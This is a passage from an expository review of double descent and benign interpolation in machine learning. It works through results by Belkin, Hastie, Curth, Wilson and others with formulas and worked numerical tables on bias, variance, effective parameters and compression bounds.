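If the gap cannot be small, a guarantee must bound the test error directly. Belkin notes that nearest neighbours with $k=1$, a common interpolating method, has had such a guarantee for decades. As the data grow, its classification error approaches a limit of at most twice that of the best possible classifier. Statisticians tended to regard this as an oddity, because a factor of two is a poor result and averaging over more neighbours removes it.

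*Simplicial interpolation* does better. It divides the input space into cells, which are triangles or their equivalents in higher dimensions, with training points at the corners. Within each cell, it draws a flat surface through the labels at the corners. Suppose the correct label is 1 everywhere in a cell, but noise has changed the label at one corner to $-1$. The prediction has the wrong sign only in a smaller copy of the cell around that corner, with half the side length. In $d$ dimensions, this copy takes up $1/2^d$ of the cell's volume, which is a quarter for $d=2$ and about a thousandth for $d=10$.

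The method reproduces the noisy label exactly and is wrong almost nowhere else. For both regression and classification, its error exceeds the best possible by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ as the dimension $d$ grows. This proves that interpolating noise can do little harm, at least for inputs with many dimensions. The result does not explain neural networks, which work quite differently.

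### The double descent curve

Nearly all of these results compare models at one size. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) varied model size from too small to fit the data to far larger than necessary. They reported that as models grow, test error first follows the textbook U, falling and then rising to a peak near the interpolation threshold. It then falls again, typically below the bottom of the U. They named this shape the *double descent* curve and presented it as an extension of the classical U-shaped curve, which forms its left-hand part.

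Belkin and colleagues tested four families of models on subsets of image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house numbers), a recorded speech dataset (TIMIT) and a dataset of newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups). The main random-feature runs used 10,000 examples.

| Model family | What increases along the horizontal axis | Where a perfect fit begins |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | Number of features, $N$ | $N=n$ |
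| Network with one hidden layer | Number of weights | About $n$ times the number of classes |
| Random forest without bootstrapping | Leaves per tree, then number of trees | When one tree has enough leaves |
| Boosted trees | Number of trees, then number of boosted forests averaged | When one boosted forest fits every label |

A *random feature* model is a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values. Only the output coefficients are fitted to the data, so the method is least squares on transformed inputs. When more than one set of coefficients fitted the data, Belkin and colleagues took the one with the smallest norm. This family gave the cleanest curves. On the digits, the model with exactly $N=n=10{,}000$ features had no predictive ability. Adding more features brought the error below the bottom of the U, and the limit of infinitely many features, a kernel machine,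 did better than any finite number.

For the neural networks, the threshold number of weights is roughly the number of examples times the number of outputs. With 4,000 digits and 10 classes, that is about 40,000 weights, or around 50 hidden units in a network with 784 inputs. By the same rule, a network would need about a billion weights to reach the threshold on ImageNet, so Belkin and colleagues placed many ImageNet models of the time in the classical regime. The rule is rough, though. Inception V3 learned 95% of the random ImageNet labels with fewer than 25 million weights, probably because getting the class right takes fewer weights than reproducing all thousand output numbers.

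They attribute the second descent to inductive bias. A larger model can represent every function that a smaller one of the same family can. More of its functions therefore fit the data perfectly, and the smallest norm among them can only stay the same or fall. In an example with 10 data points, a model with 40 random features produced a jagged curve with a norm of about 695, while one with 4,000 features produced a smooth-looking curve with a norm of about 159. If the true function is smooth, the smoother curve is a better guess.

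For labels without noise, Belkin and colleagues proved a bound on the error of an interpolating function, and this bound grows with the function's norm. Zhang and colleagues had already found that transforming the digits with a better set of input features raised the norm of the minimum-norm solution from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error. A smaller norm is therefore evidence of lower test error only among models that share the same kind of features.

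Two details of the experiments weaken the evidence that model size alone causes double descent. First, each network below the threshold started from the trained weights of a smaller one, while networks above it started from random values. When Belkin and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with random starts throughout, they could still make out the double descent, but results varied much more between runs. Second, for trees and boosting, the horizontal axis measures something different past the threshold. A forest first grows by adding leaves to a single tree, then by averaging more trees. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar later based a re-analysis on this switch.

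### A case with an exact answer

Linear regression makes it possible to calculate the whole curve. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, studied the minimum-norm least squares solution when the label is a linear function of $p$ input variables plus noise. In their simplest case, the variables are independent of one another and each has variance 1. Let $r^2$ be the sum of the squared true coefficients, which here equals the variance of the true function, and let $\gamma=p/n$ be the number of parameters per observation. As $n$ and $p$ grow with $\gamma$ fixed, the expected squared error at a new input, not counting the noise in the new label, approaches

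$$R(\gamma)=\begin{cases}\sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \gamma<1,\\[2ex] r^2\Big(1-\dfrac1\gamma\Big)+\sigma^2\,\dfrac{1}{\gamma-1} & \gamma>1.\end{cases}$$

Below the threshold, least squares has no bias, so all the error is variance. Above it, the first term is squared bias and the second is variance. The bias arises because the minimum-norm solution can only combine the $n$ training inputs, which span an $n$-dimensional subspace of the $p$-dimensional space. On average, a randomly oriented subspace of this size captures a share $n/p=1/\gamma$ of the squared length of the true coefficients, and the method misses the rest.

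The variance term explains the peak. When $p$ is close to $n$, there are about as many equations as unknowns, so the model can fit the noise only with huge coefficients. With many more variables than observations, it can spread the same fit over more variables and keep each coefficient small.

With $\sigma^2=1$ and $r^2=5$, the formula gives these values:

| $\gamma$ | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error |
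|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

A method that ignores the data and always predicts zero has an excess error of $r^2=5$. The curve peaks at the threshold, as Belkin and colleagues described, and falls just beyond it, but it has no first descent. Least squares has no bias here for extra parameters to remove, so below the threshold the error only rises with $\gamma$, starting from zero at $\gamma=0$. The lowest error above the threshold is $2r\sigma-\sigma^2\approx3.47$, at $\gamma\approx1.8$, and ordinary least squares does better than that whenever $\gamma$ is below about 0.78. When the signal is no stronger than the noise ($r^2\le\sigma^2$), interpolation is always worse than predicting zero.

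Past the threshold, adding parameters raises bias and lowers variance. This is still a tradeoff, but in the opposite direction from the textbook one.

The formula also implies that adding data can increase the error. For a model with 220 coefficients, 110 observations give $\gamma=2$ and an excess error of about 3.5. With 200 observations, $\gamma=1.1$ and the excess error is about 10.5, so nearly doubling the data roughly triples the error.

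### When more parameters than observations win

The simple case gives large models an unfair disadvantage by assuming that the model always contains every variable that matters. A small $\gamma$ then means a problem with few relevant variables and plenty of data. In practice, someone with a fixed data set chooses how many variables to include, and a smaller model leaves out some of the signal.

Hastie and colleagues covered this with a *misspecified* model, in which the label also depends on variables that the regression does not include. Let $m$ be the share of the signal in the missing variables. Their part of the signal, $r^2m$, is lost to prediction, and it also acts as extra noise in the training labels. The error becomes

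$$R(\gamma)=\begin{cases} r^2m+(r^2m+\sigma^2)\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \gamma<1,\\[2ex] r^2m+r^2(1-m)\Big(1-\dfrac1\gamma\Big)+(r^2m+\sigma^2)\,\dfrac{1}{\gamma-1} & \gamma>1.\end{cases}$$

Adding variables now reduces $m$, which Hastie and colleagues modelled as $m=(1+\gamma)^{-a}$. A small $a$ means the signal is spread over many variables. With $a=1.5$ and the same $r^2=5$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the error does descend twice. Below the threshold it falls from 5 at $\gamma=0$ to about 4.93 near $\gamma=0.1$, and past the peak it falls again, to about 4.33 near $\gamma=3.5$.

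The interpolating model has lower error because the small model misses most of the signal. At $\gamma=0.1$, the missing variables account for 4.33 of the error, and including more of them would quickly raise the variance. At $\gamma=3.5$, they account for only 0.52. The margin is modest, and both models barely improve on predicting zero. In this setting, the error also rises again for larger $\gamma$, reaching about 4.64 at $\gamma=10$. Hastie and colleagues also found that a well-chosen ridge penalty gives lower error than the interpolating solution at every $\gamma$ when the variables are uncorrelated.

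Very large models do best when the data have a different structure, in which a few hidden quantities drive both the label and the inputs, and each input variable is a noisy measurement of those quantities. Every extra variable then helps to average out the measurement noise. In this case, Hastie and colleagues found that the error falls throughout the range above the threshold and is lowest when there are far more variables than observations.

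It is uncertain how much of this carries over to neural networks. If a very wide network's weights hardly move during training, the network behaves approximately like a linear model in those weights, and gradient descent from a suitable start finds the minimum-norm fit. Hastie and colleagues caution that the correspondence holds only under that condition. Most networks also learn their features from the data, whereas linear regression uses features chosen in advance.

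### Earlier sightings

Belkin and colleagues suggested that researchers had overlooked double descent for practical reasons. Classical statisticians mostly worked with a small, fixed set of variables, and when they used richer models, they nearly always added a regularisation penalty, which flattens the peak in test error. In neural networks the peak is narrow, and early stopping can hide it.

The behaviour had been in print for about thirty years, mainly in physics and pattern recognition. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, traced it to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues showed it experimentally for classifiers fitted by minimum-norm linear regression. They plotted error against the number of observations instead of the number of parameters, so their result is the sample-size effect in the example above. In 1990, Opper and colleagues proved that,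 in particular settings, the minimum-norm solution improves as soon as one moves away from the peak in either direction.

In 1998, Skurichina and Duin found that adding random variables could improve a classifier where it performed worst. In 2000, Duin published curves on real data that look much like those of Belkin and colleagues. Loog and colleagues acknowledge that the new finding in 2018 was that the pattern also appears in two-layer neural networks and random forests.

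The older work also shows that the peak depends on the fitting method as well as on the number of parameters. In Duin's experiments, the linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin, showed no peak. Analytic results for a closely related classifier also show no peak.

### How recent reviews put it

Researchers still disagree about how surprising this is. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review written for physicists, call double descent a "striking departure" from the classical picture. Wilson argues that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did", and reproduces both benign interpolation and double descent with simple linear models.

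The two sides disagree more about what counts as classical than about the facts, since Lavie and colleagues also explain the effect with a linear model. They fit a curve to noisy data with a sum of Legendre polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial of each degree. In the usual scaling, higher-degree polynomials need larger coefficients to have the same effect, so the minimum-norm fit uses mostly low degrees to capture the main shape, and small amounts of high degrees to pass through the remaining noise. Averaged over three target functions, the error depended sharply on the number of polynomials below the threshold, but almost any large number above it worked well. Lavie and colleagues regard this insensitivity as a strong practical reason to choose a large model when it is expensive and can be trained only once.

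They also distinguish three outcomes of a perfect fit to noisy data. The fit is *benign* when predictions are nearly right almost everywhere, *tempered* when they are roughly right but noticeably worse because the model fitted the noise, and *catastrophic* when they are wrong everywhere, as at the peak of double descent. It is more useful to ask which outcome a method produces than whether perfect fit is harmful in general.

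Zhao interprets double descent as mainly a variance effect that is compatible with the bias-variance decomposition, and warns against concluding that larger models are always better. Sterkenburg and colleagues likewise see no conflict between the experiments and learning theory, because the networks in the experiments do not meet the conditions of the theory's theorems.

The peak may matter little to people who train large models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the peak generally does not appear in studies of how language models and image-processing transformers improve with size. This is probably because practitioners already use early stopping and similar measures, which remove it.

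## The case that the tradeoff holds once complexity is measured differently

Double descent is usually plotted against the number of parameters. Some researchers accept the measured errors but object to this measure of complexity. Curth and colleagues (2023) argue that the double descent curves for trees, boosting and linear regression become U-shaped again when one measures complexity by how much a method averages its training labels. Wilson argues that decades-old theory already explains why very flexible models predict well, as long as one considers the simplicity of the function that training selects rather than the size of the class it came from. Unlike Curth and colleagues, Wilson calls "trade-off" a misnomer, because some flexible models have both low bias and low variance.

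### Switching from one tree to many

Curth and colleagues repeated three of the experiments in which Belkin and colleagues reported double descent, mainly on 10,000 MNIST digits. In each, they found that the way parameters are added changes partway along the horizontal axis, and that the second descent begins exactly at that point.

The change is easiest to see in trees, where the left part of Belkin and colleagues' axis measures the size of one tree and the right part measures the number of fully grown trees in the average. They had to switch because a tree cannot have more leaves than there are training points, and it often stops growing sooner, once every leaf contains only one class.

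Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves per tree and the number of trees separately. With the number of trees fixed, test error followed a U-shaped curve, or fell and then levelled off, as the trees gained leaves. With the number of leaves fixed, error fell and then levelled off as they added trees. Double descent appeared only when they plotted the two changes in sequence, first growing a single tree to full size and then adding more full-sized trees. They could move the peak, or remove it, by starting to add trees earlier, while the single tree was still small.

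Boosting gave the same result. Belkin and colleagues first added trees to one boosted model, then averaged several such models. Error followed a U-shaped or L-shaped curve as the number of boosting rounds increased, and an L-shaped curve as more models were averaged.

An L-shaped error curve supports the tradeoff less strongly than a U-shaped one does. Adding trees never raised the error, so the classical advice to stop at a medium size doesn't help in choosing the number of trees.

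*There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests* (Buschjäger and Morik, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion from learning theory. The standard bound for a weighted average of classifiers depends on the average complexity of its members, not the sum. By this reasoning, a forest of 256 trees with 1,000 leaves each is only as complex as one such tree, although it has 256,000 leaves in total. Adding full-sized trees therefore doesn't increase the forest's complexity, and the second descent becomes a vertical drop when error is plotted against complexity. *To Bag is to Prune* (2020) had already argued that double descent disappears from forests if capacity means tree depth, since extra trees only add regularisation.

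Buschjäger and Morik tested this on five data sets, using forests of 256 trees and raising the limit on leaves per tree from 2 to 16,384. Forest error fell steadily on four data sets, and the forests overfitted slightly on the fifth. The error of single trees followed the classical U-shaped curve on four of the five. The forests had a higher estimated complexity than the single trees on four data sets but still predicted better. Buschjäger and Morik conclude that complexity does not predict how well a forest performs. Their way of counting leaves removes the double descent curve but does not explain why forests predict well.

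Averaging also flattens the peak in neural networks, which Curth and colleagues left out of their study. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained image networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 after randomising 20% of the training labels. Single networks showed the usual peak in test loss. An average over eight training runs with added noise, which approximates averaging over the networks that are plausible given the data, showed no pronounced peak. With fully random labels, at a width near the peak, single networks had a mean loss of 8.66 and the average had a loss of 2.30. Giving all ten classes equal probability also produces a loss of 2.30.

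That comparison changes the training procedure as well as the averaging, so Cheng and Spiegel also averaged ordinarily trained networks. With 20% noise, averaging 32 or more networks removed the rise in classification error between two widths near the peak. With fully random labels, averaging 16 did not remove the rise in loss.

### The hidden switch in linear regression

The random-feature experiment seems to allow only one way to add parameters, which is to add features. Curth and colleagues found a second by rewriting the minimum-norm solution.

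Suppose there are more features than observations. The $n$ training inputs then span only $n$ directions in the feature space. Let the columns of $V$ be perpendicular directions of length one that span the same space, let $B=XV$ hold the coordinates of the training inputs along them, and let $b=V^\top x_0$ hold those of a new input. Since $X=BV^\top$ and $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix, the minimum-norm prediction becomes

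$$x_0^\top X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y = b^\top B^\top(BB^\top)^{-1}y = b^\top B^{-1}y .$$

The right-hand side is ordinary least squares with $n$ coefficients. In the example with one training point, $x=(1,2)$ and $y=5$, the only direction is $(1,2)/\sqrt5$. The training point has coordinate $\sqrt5$ along it, so the fitted coefficient is $5/\sqrt5=\sqrt5$. The new input $(1,0)$ has coordinate $1/\sqrt5$, so the prediction is $\sqrt5\cdot 1/\sqrt5=1$, as before.

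So the labels determine at most $n$ coefficients. Adding more features beyond that only changes the directions, which the method computes from the inputs without using the labels. With centred inputs, these directions are the *principal components* of the data, along which the inputs vary most. Regression then has two settings, the number of components it fits and the number of *excess features*, which is the total number of features minus the number of components. In the original experiment, the number of components first rises to $n$ with no excess features, then stays at $n$ while the number of excess features grows.

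When Curth and colleagues varied the two settings separately, the error curve was U-shaped in the number of components and L-shaped in the number of excess features. They moved the peak by fixing the components at fewer than $n$ and then adding excess features. By alternating between adding components and adding excess features, they produced curves with several peaks. Some of these models showed a second descent without ever reaching zero training error, so interpolation does not cause it.

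Excess features help because they make least squares less sensitive to noise in the labels. Least squares divides by the spread of the inputs along each direction, so it magnifies that noise along directions where the inputs barely vary. Curth and colleagues found that excess features increased the spread most in the directions where it was smallest.

The regression case defends the U less convincingly than the tree case. With trees, the experimenter decides when to stop growing one tree and start averaging several. In regression, someone who keeps adding features and always takes the smallest-norm best fit reaches the peak at $n$ features without changing the procedure. The two settings explain the peak, but they don't make it an artefact of the experiment.

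### Effective parameters

Finding the hidden axes for every new method would be laborious, so Curth and colleagues looked for one measure that covers them all. Every method in their study is a smoother, with a vector of weights $s(x)$ on the training labels for each input $x$. For any $m$ inputs $x'_1,\dots,x'_m$, they define the effective number of parameters as

$$p_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert s(x'_j)\rVert^2,\qquad \lVert s(x)\rVert^2=\sum_{i=1}^n s_i(x)^2 .$$

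For *k*-nearest neighbours, which has $k$ weights of $1/k$, the squared length is $k\times 1/k^2=1/k$ at every input, so $p_{\text{eff}}=n/k$. With 1,000 training points and $k=10$, $p_{\text{eff}}$ is 100. At the training inputs, the measure also equals the degrees of freedom when a method predicts the average label, uses least squares with $p\le n$ coefficients, or fits the data perfectly. The ratio $n/p_{\text{eff}}$ is therefore the number of neighbours that a method in effect averages over.

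Degrees of freedom, as defined for Mallows' $C_p$, add up the weight each training label gets in its own prediction. A new input has no label in the training data, so Curth and colleagues chose a definition based on the length of the vector of weights on the training labels, which can be computed for any input.

The value of $p_{\text{eff}}$ depends heavily on the inputs at which it is measured. At the training inputs, an interpolating linear smoother has $p_{\text{eff}}=n$ however large the model is. At new inputs it can spread its weights over many labels, which lowers $p_{\text{eff}}$. In all three experiments, $p_{\text{eff}}$ at the test inputs rose until the switch and never rose after it. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against $p_{\text{eff}}$ at the test inputs, the points of the second descent moved back to the left. Very large interpolating models then sat among models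 with few effective parameters, and the plots looked like U-shaped curves again.

The linear regression that Hastie and colleagues solved exactly shows what the folding does. The variance of a linear smoother is $\sigma^2\lVert s(x_0)\rVert^2$, so $p_{\text{eff}}$ at new inputs is $n$ times the variance divided by $\sigma^2$. Write $v=p_{\text{eff}}/n$. Above the threshold, the variance formula gives $v=1/(\gamma-1)$, and substituting this into the error formula gives

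$$\text{excess error}=\frac{r^2}{1+v}+\sigma^2 v .$$

As $v$ grows, the squared bias falls and the variance rises, as in the textbook tradeoff. With $r^2=5$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the minimum is 3.47 at $v\approx1.24$, the same minimum as on the original curve. The tradeoff reversed past the threshold only because complexity was measured by the number of coefficients.

Below the threshold, least squares has no bias and the excess error is $\sigma^2 v$, which is a straight line in $v$. The folded plot therefore has two branches. At $v=1$, a model with half as many coefficients as observations has an excess error of 1, and one with twice as many has an excess error of 3.5. Determining the error therefore requires knowing which branch the model is on as well as its number of effective parameters.

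### Whether the measure predicts error

According to the tradeoff, greater complexity lowers bias and raises variance. If complexity is measured as the squared length of the weights a model puts on the training labels, and those weights don't depend on the labels, then variance is proportional to complexity. The variance part of the folded U is therefore true by definition, but whether bias falls as complexity rises remains an empirical question.

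Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, point out that the measure reflects variance alone, and propose one that can include bias. They start from optimism at new inputs, meaning test error minus training error. Ordinary least squares with $d$ well-chosen variables has an optimism of

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac dn+\frac{d}{n-d-1}\Big).$$

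Any other method's degrees of freedom is the $d$ that gives the same optimism here, and it always lies between 0 and $n-1$. The *emergent* version uses the real labels and so includes bias. The *intrinsic* version trains and tests the method on pure noise, which leaves only variance.

The table applies these measures to the same linear regression, with $r^2=5$, $\sigma^2=1$ and a large $n$. Complexity values are given as multiples of $n$.

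| Coefficients per observation, $\gamma$ | Excess error | Effective parameters at new inputs | Intrinsic degrees of freedom | Emergent degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 10.45 | 10.00 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 4.61 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.83 |

The model with ten coefficients per observation is the simplest of the five by either variance-based measure. Its emergent degrees of freedom are high because its bias is large.

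Emergent degrees of freedom do separate good interpolating models from bad ones, but only because they are calculated from test error. An interpolating model has zero training error, so its optimism equals its test error, and its emergent degrees of freedom are that test error on another scale. Patil and colleagues say openly that they estimate prediction error first, for example by cross-validation, and derive complexity from it. The measure is useful for comparing very different methods on one scale, but it cannot be used to forecast which of them will predict best.

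Curth and colleagues' measure can be used to predict which models will have lower test error, because computing it requires test inputs but no test labels. They tested this on boosted trees with six tree sizes and seven learning rates. Among the combinations that reached almost zero training error, those with fewer effective parameters had lower test error, and the one with the fewest had the lowest. It did about as well as the best non-interpolating model, which they had chosen using the test errors. They call this evidence anecdotal, which is fair for a single method.

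Choosing the interpolating model with the fewest effective parameters can also select a worse model. In the regression of Hastie and colleagues where some relevant variables are missing, with the signal spread as before ($a=1.5$), the model with 3.5 coefficients per observation has $0.4n$ effective parameters and an excess error of 4.33. The model with 10 has only $0.11n$ effective parameters, but its excess error is 4.64. As a minimum-norm model grows in this setting, its predictions shrink towards zero. They become very stable and increasingly biased, but the effective parameter count reflects only the stability.

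For the non-neural methods, I think effective parameters explain why a huge model can have low variance, and they help us choose between models with similar bias.

### A flexible model with a preference for simple solutions

Wilson does not need a new count of parameters. The proposal is to let the model be as flexible as one likes and rely on a soft inductive bias. In the running example, the high-order polynomial $f(x)=\sum_j w_jx^j$, one fits the coefficients by minimising

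$$\text{data misfit}+\sum_j c^{\,j}w_j^2,\qquad c>1 .$$

If the misfit carries enough weight, the polynomial passes through every point, and the penalty only decides between the polynomials that do.

A small example shows why it matters that the penalty grows with the order. Every cubic through the points $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ has the form $x+k\,x(x-1)(x-2)$, and $k=0$ gives the straight line. If the penalty weights all coefficients equally ($c=1$), the cubic with the smallest penalty has $k=-1/7$ and predicts 2.14 at $x=3$. If it weights each order ten times as heavily as the one before ($c=10$), the cubic with the smallest penalty has $k\approx-0.01$ and predicts 2.94, close to the line's value of 3. Both cubics fit the points perfectly and both penalties favour small coefficients, so the predictions differ only because the second penalty grows with the order.

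Wilson compared polynomials of order 2, order 15, and order 15 with a penalty that grows with the order of each term, on three regression problems of varying difficulty and sample size. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the other two on all three. In a well-known textbook result, a Bayesian comparison of models picks a polynomial of medium order. Wilson attributes this to a penalty that treats all coefficients alike. With a growing penalty, the same comparison could have favoured an arbitrarily high order. Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, likewise trace double descent to the assumptions one makes about the coefficients, and see no conflict between it and a preference for simpler models.

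### The countable-hypothesis bound

For the theory behind this preference, Wilson turns to a bound that charges each classifier its own price. Uniform convergence charges every classifier in a class the same price, which depends on the size of the class. Now suppose that, before seeing any data, one gives each classifier $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. These weights are the *prior*. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier satisfies

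$$L_D(h)\le L_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}} .$$

As before, $L_D(h)$ is the true error and $L_S(h)$ the training error. The square root is the penalty for $h$. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, like the margin for a finite class, except that each classifier $h$ has its own failure probability, $\delta P(h)$. These probabilities add up to at most $\delta$. If the class is finite and all the weights $P(h)$ are equal, the penalty again depends on $\ln|H|$.

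The bound holds even if the prior is wrong, though a poor choice makes it loose. Wilson's choice is $P(h)=2^{-K(h)}$, where $K(h)$ is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of $h$, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can compute that length in general, but the size of any compressed file that reproduces $h$ gives an upper limit. If the file has $C$ bits, then $\ln(1/P(h))\le C\ln2+2\ln C$. To use the bound, one trains a network, measures its training error, compresses the network and records the file size.

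With 50,000 training images and $\delta=0.05$, the formula above adds about 15 to the training error of a network with a million weights stored at 32 bits each. This bound is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the network fits perfectly and compresses to 1,000 bytes, the formula bounds its true error below 24%. Wilson cites 2022 work in which Lotfi and colleagues bounded the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 at 16.6%. To get the same bound from the formula above, a network that fits perfectly would have to compress to about 500 bytes.

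The bound also separates real labels from random ones, which Zhang and colleagues had said any good measure should do. A random label from ten classes takes 3.3 bits to record, so a classifier that reproduces 50,000 of them takes about 166,000 bits on average, whatever code is used. The complexity term is then above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. VC dimension gives the same uninformative bound for real and random labels, because it depends only on what the network could have fitted.

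When some labels are noisy, the bound supports restricting fit. Suppose that one label in five is random. Each label then carries about 1.25 bits of unpredictable information, and a classifier that reproduces them all has to store it. Its test error bound is therefore about 0.66 however many examples there are, although the best possible error is 0.18. A classifier that ignores the noise has a training error near 0.18, and if it compresses to 500 bytes, its bound is about 0.35.

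The bound accounts for what Wilson calls "benign overfitting", a model's ability to fit pure noise while predicting well on structured data. It does not account for benign interpolation, in which a model fits noisy training labels with little loss of accuracy on new data. For that case, Wilson fits a Gaussian process, which is a kernel method, to CIFAR-10 with some labels altered. The model fits every training label and still predicts reasonably well, but its accuracy falls steadily as the share of altered labels grows.

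### The objection that simplicity is only a name

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the explanatory step because they know of no theorem that links the simplicity of a single function to good prediction. The newer accounts call a property such as a small norm or a short description "simplicity". Sterkenburg and colleagues think these accounts rely on that label where earlier accounts relied on a theorem.

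One of their reasons is that the simplicity of a single function depends on the language used to describe it. In ordinary notation, $f(x)=x$ is shorter than the cubic that fits the same three points modulo 19, but the cubic is shorter in a language with a built-in symbol for it. Capacity does not depend on notation in this way, because it measures how many labellings a class of functions can produce.

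The compression bound is a theorem about individual functions, so it looks like a counterexample, but Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that its guarantee depends on the prior. The bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data are short under the chosen code, and the theorem doesn't make that likely. Lotfi and colleagues justify expecting it by appealing to the structure in real-world data, which is an assumption about the world. Counting also supports the objection, since at most $2^K$ functions can have a weight of $2^{-K}$ or more. The guarantee therefore comes from belonging to a small set fixed in advance, and a small set of very complicated functions would give the same guarantee.

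Wilson can fairly reply that the bound itself needs no assumption about the data. One can evaluate it on a single trained network, and if the file is small and the training error low, the guarantee holds under whatever code one fixed beforehand. The assumption is needed only to explain why the file turned out small. For that, Wilson cites Goldblum and colleagues (2024), who found that neural networks, especially large ones, tend towards functions of low Kolmogorov complexity, and that real data sets also tend to have low complexity. Changing the programming language alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be decisive when the whole budget is about 4,000 bits.

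I think the objection survives in a narrower form. We know before training that a low-capacity class will have a small gap, but the compression bound can show this only after training, and only for the particular network that was trained. It certifies a good network but doesn't explain why training produced one. Sterkenburg and colleagues also note that the bound is essentially structural risk minimisation with weights based on description length, and ask whether it is then a form of regularisation after all. Wilson accepts the similarity but says that people have mostly used structural risk minimisation to limit capacity, and rarely to justify arbitrarily flexible models.

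Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to close the gap. The claim that the world is simple explains little, since the main evidence for it is the success of machine learning. Another idea is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. The most testable is that a given preference suits some domains and not others. They cite Teney and colleagues, who argue that the simplicity bias of standard networks is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to data in tables.

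The polynomial example behaves the same way. If the three points are instead $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,8)$, which lie on $x^3$, the right answer at $x=3$ is 27. The penalty that penalises every order equally now predicts 26.6, and the steep penalty, which did so well on the line, predicts 23.9.

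## Predicting at the training inputs or at new inputs

The polynomial examples test predictions at $x=3$, which is not a training input. Curth argues that much of the disagreement over perfect fit comes from whether predictions are made at the training inputs or at new ones. If a model will be used at new inputs, and its predictions are smoother there than at its training points, restricting its fit may be unnecessary. If it must predict new noisy labels at the training inputs, overfitting remains a concern.

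### At the training inputs, all perfect fits have the same error

The claim about recurring inputs has a short proof. Hold the training inputs fixed and suppose that a model interpolates, so that $\hat f(x_i)=y_i=f^*(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$. As Geman and colleagues observed of a curve drawn through every point, the bias is then zero and the variance is $\sigma^2$. A fresh label $\tilde y_i=f^*(x_i)+\tilde\varepsilon_i$ brings independent noise of its own, which gives

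$$\mathrm{ERR}_{\text{in}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde y_i-y_i)^2\big]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_i)^2\big]=2\sigma^2 .$$

The result does not depend on the number of parameters, the size of the coefficients or the training procedure. A model just large enough to interpolate has the same in-sample error as one a thousand times larger, so a second descent cannot occur at fixed inputs. The best possible predictor, $f^*$, has an error of $\sigma^2$, so every interpolating model has an excess error of $\sigma^2$. More data do not reduce this excess, so interpolating noisy labels is never benign at the training inputs.

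Curth and colleagues prove that a second descent is impossible at the training inputs for any loss function, because an interpolating model's loss there depends only on the old and new labels. In two-class classification where noise flips each label with probability $q$, the old and new labels disagree when noise flips exactly one of them, which happens with probability $2q(1-q)$. With $q=0.1$, an interpolating model is wrong on 18% of the new labels, compared with 10% for the best classifier.

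Methods that average over observations can have much lower in-sample error than interpolation. Least squares with $p$ coefficients has an in-sample error of $\sigma^2(1+p/n)$ if the true function is linear in those variables. With 10 coefficients and 100 observations, that is $1.1\sigma^2$. The error rises linearly with $p$ and reaches $2\sigma^2$ at $p=n$, where the model interpolates.

### Why a new input changes the ranking

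A new input has no training label to copy. Suppose there are two training points, at $x=0$ and $x=1$, the true function is $f^*(x)=x$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2=0.25$. We can compare one-nearest-neighbour prediction, which interpolates the training data, with averaging the two training labels.

At the training input 0, one neighbour has no bias and a variance of 0.25. The average of both labels is 0.5 in expectation, so it has a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.125. Leaving out the noise in the new label, the error is 0.25 for one neighbour and 0.375 for two. The interpolating method has the lower error despite its higher variance, because the only alternative averages in the label of a distant point.

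At the new input 0.4, the one-neighbour method predicts the label at 0. Its squared bias is $0.4^2=0.16$ and its variance is still 0.25, so its error is 0.41. The two-neighbour method predicts 0.5 on average, with a squared bias of $0.1^2=0.01$ and a variance of 0.125, so its error is 0.135. The two-neighbour method is less complex, yet it now has both lower bias and lower variance.

A third method, the straight line through both points, also interpolates. At 0.4 it puts weight 0.6 on the first label and 0.4 on the second, so it has no bias, and its variance is $0.25\times(0.36+0.16)=0.13$. The table also gives the average over new inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1.

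| Method | Error at training input 0 | Error at new input 0.4 | Average error over new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neighbour | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Two neighbours | 0.375 | 0.135 | 0.21 |
| Line through both points | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

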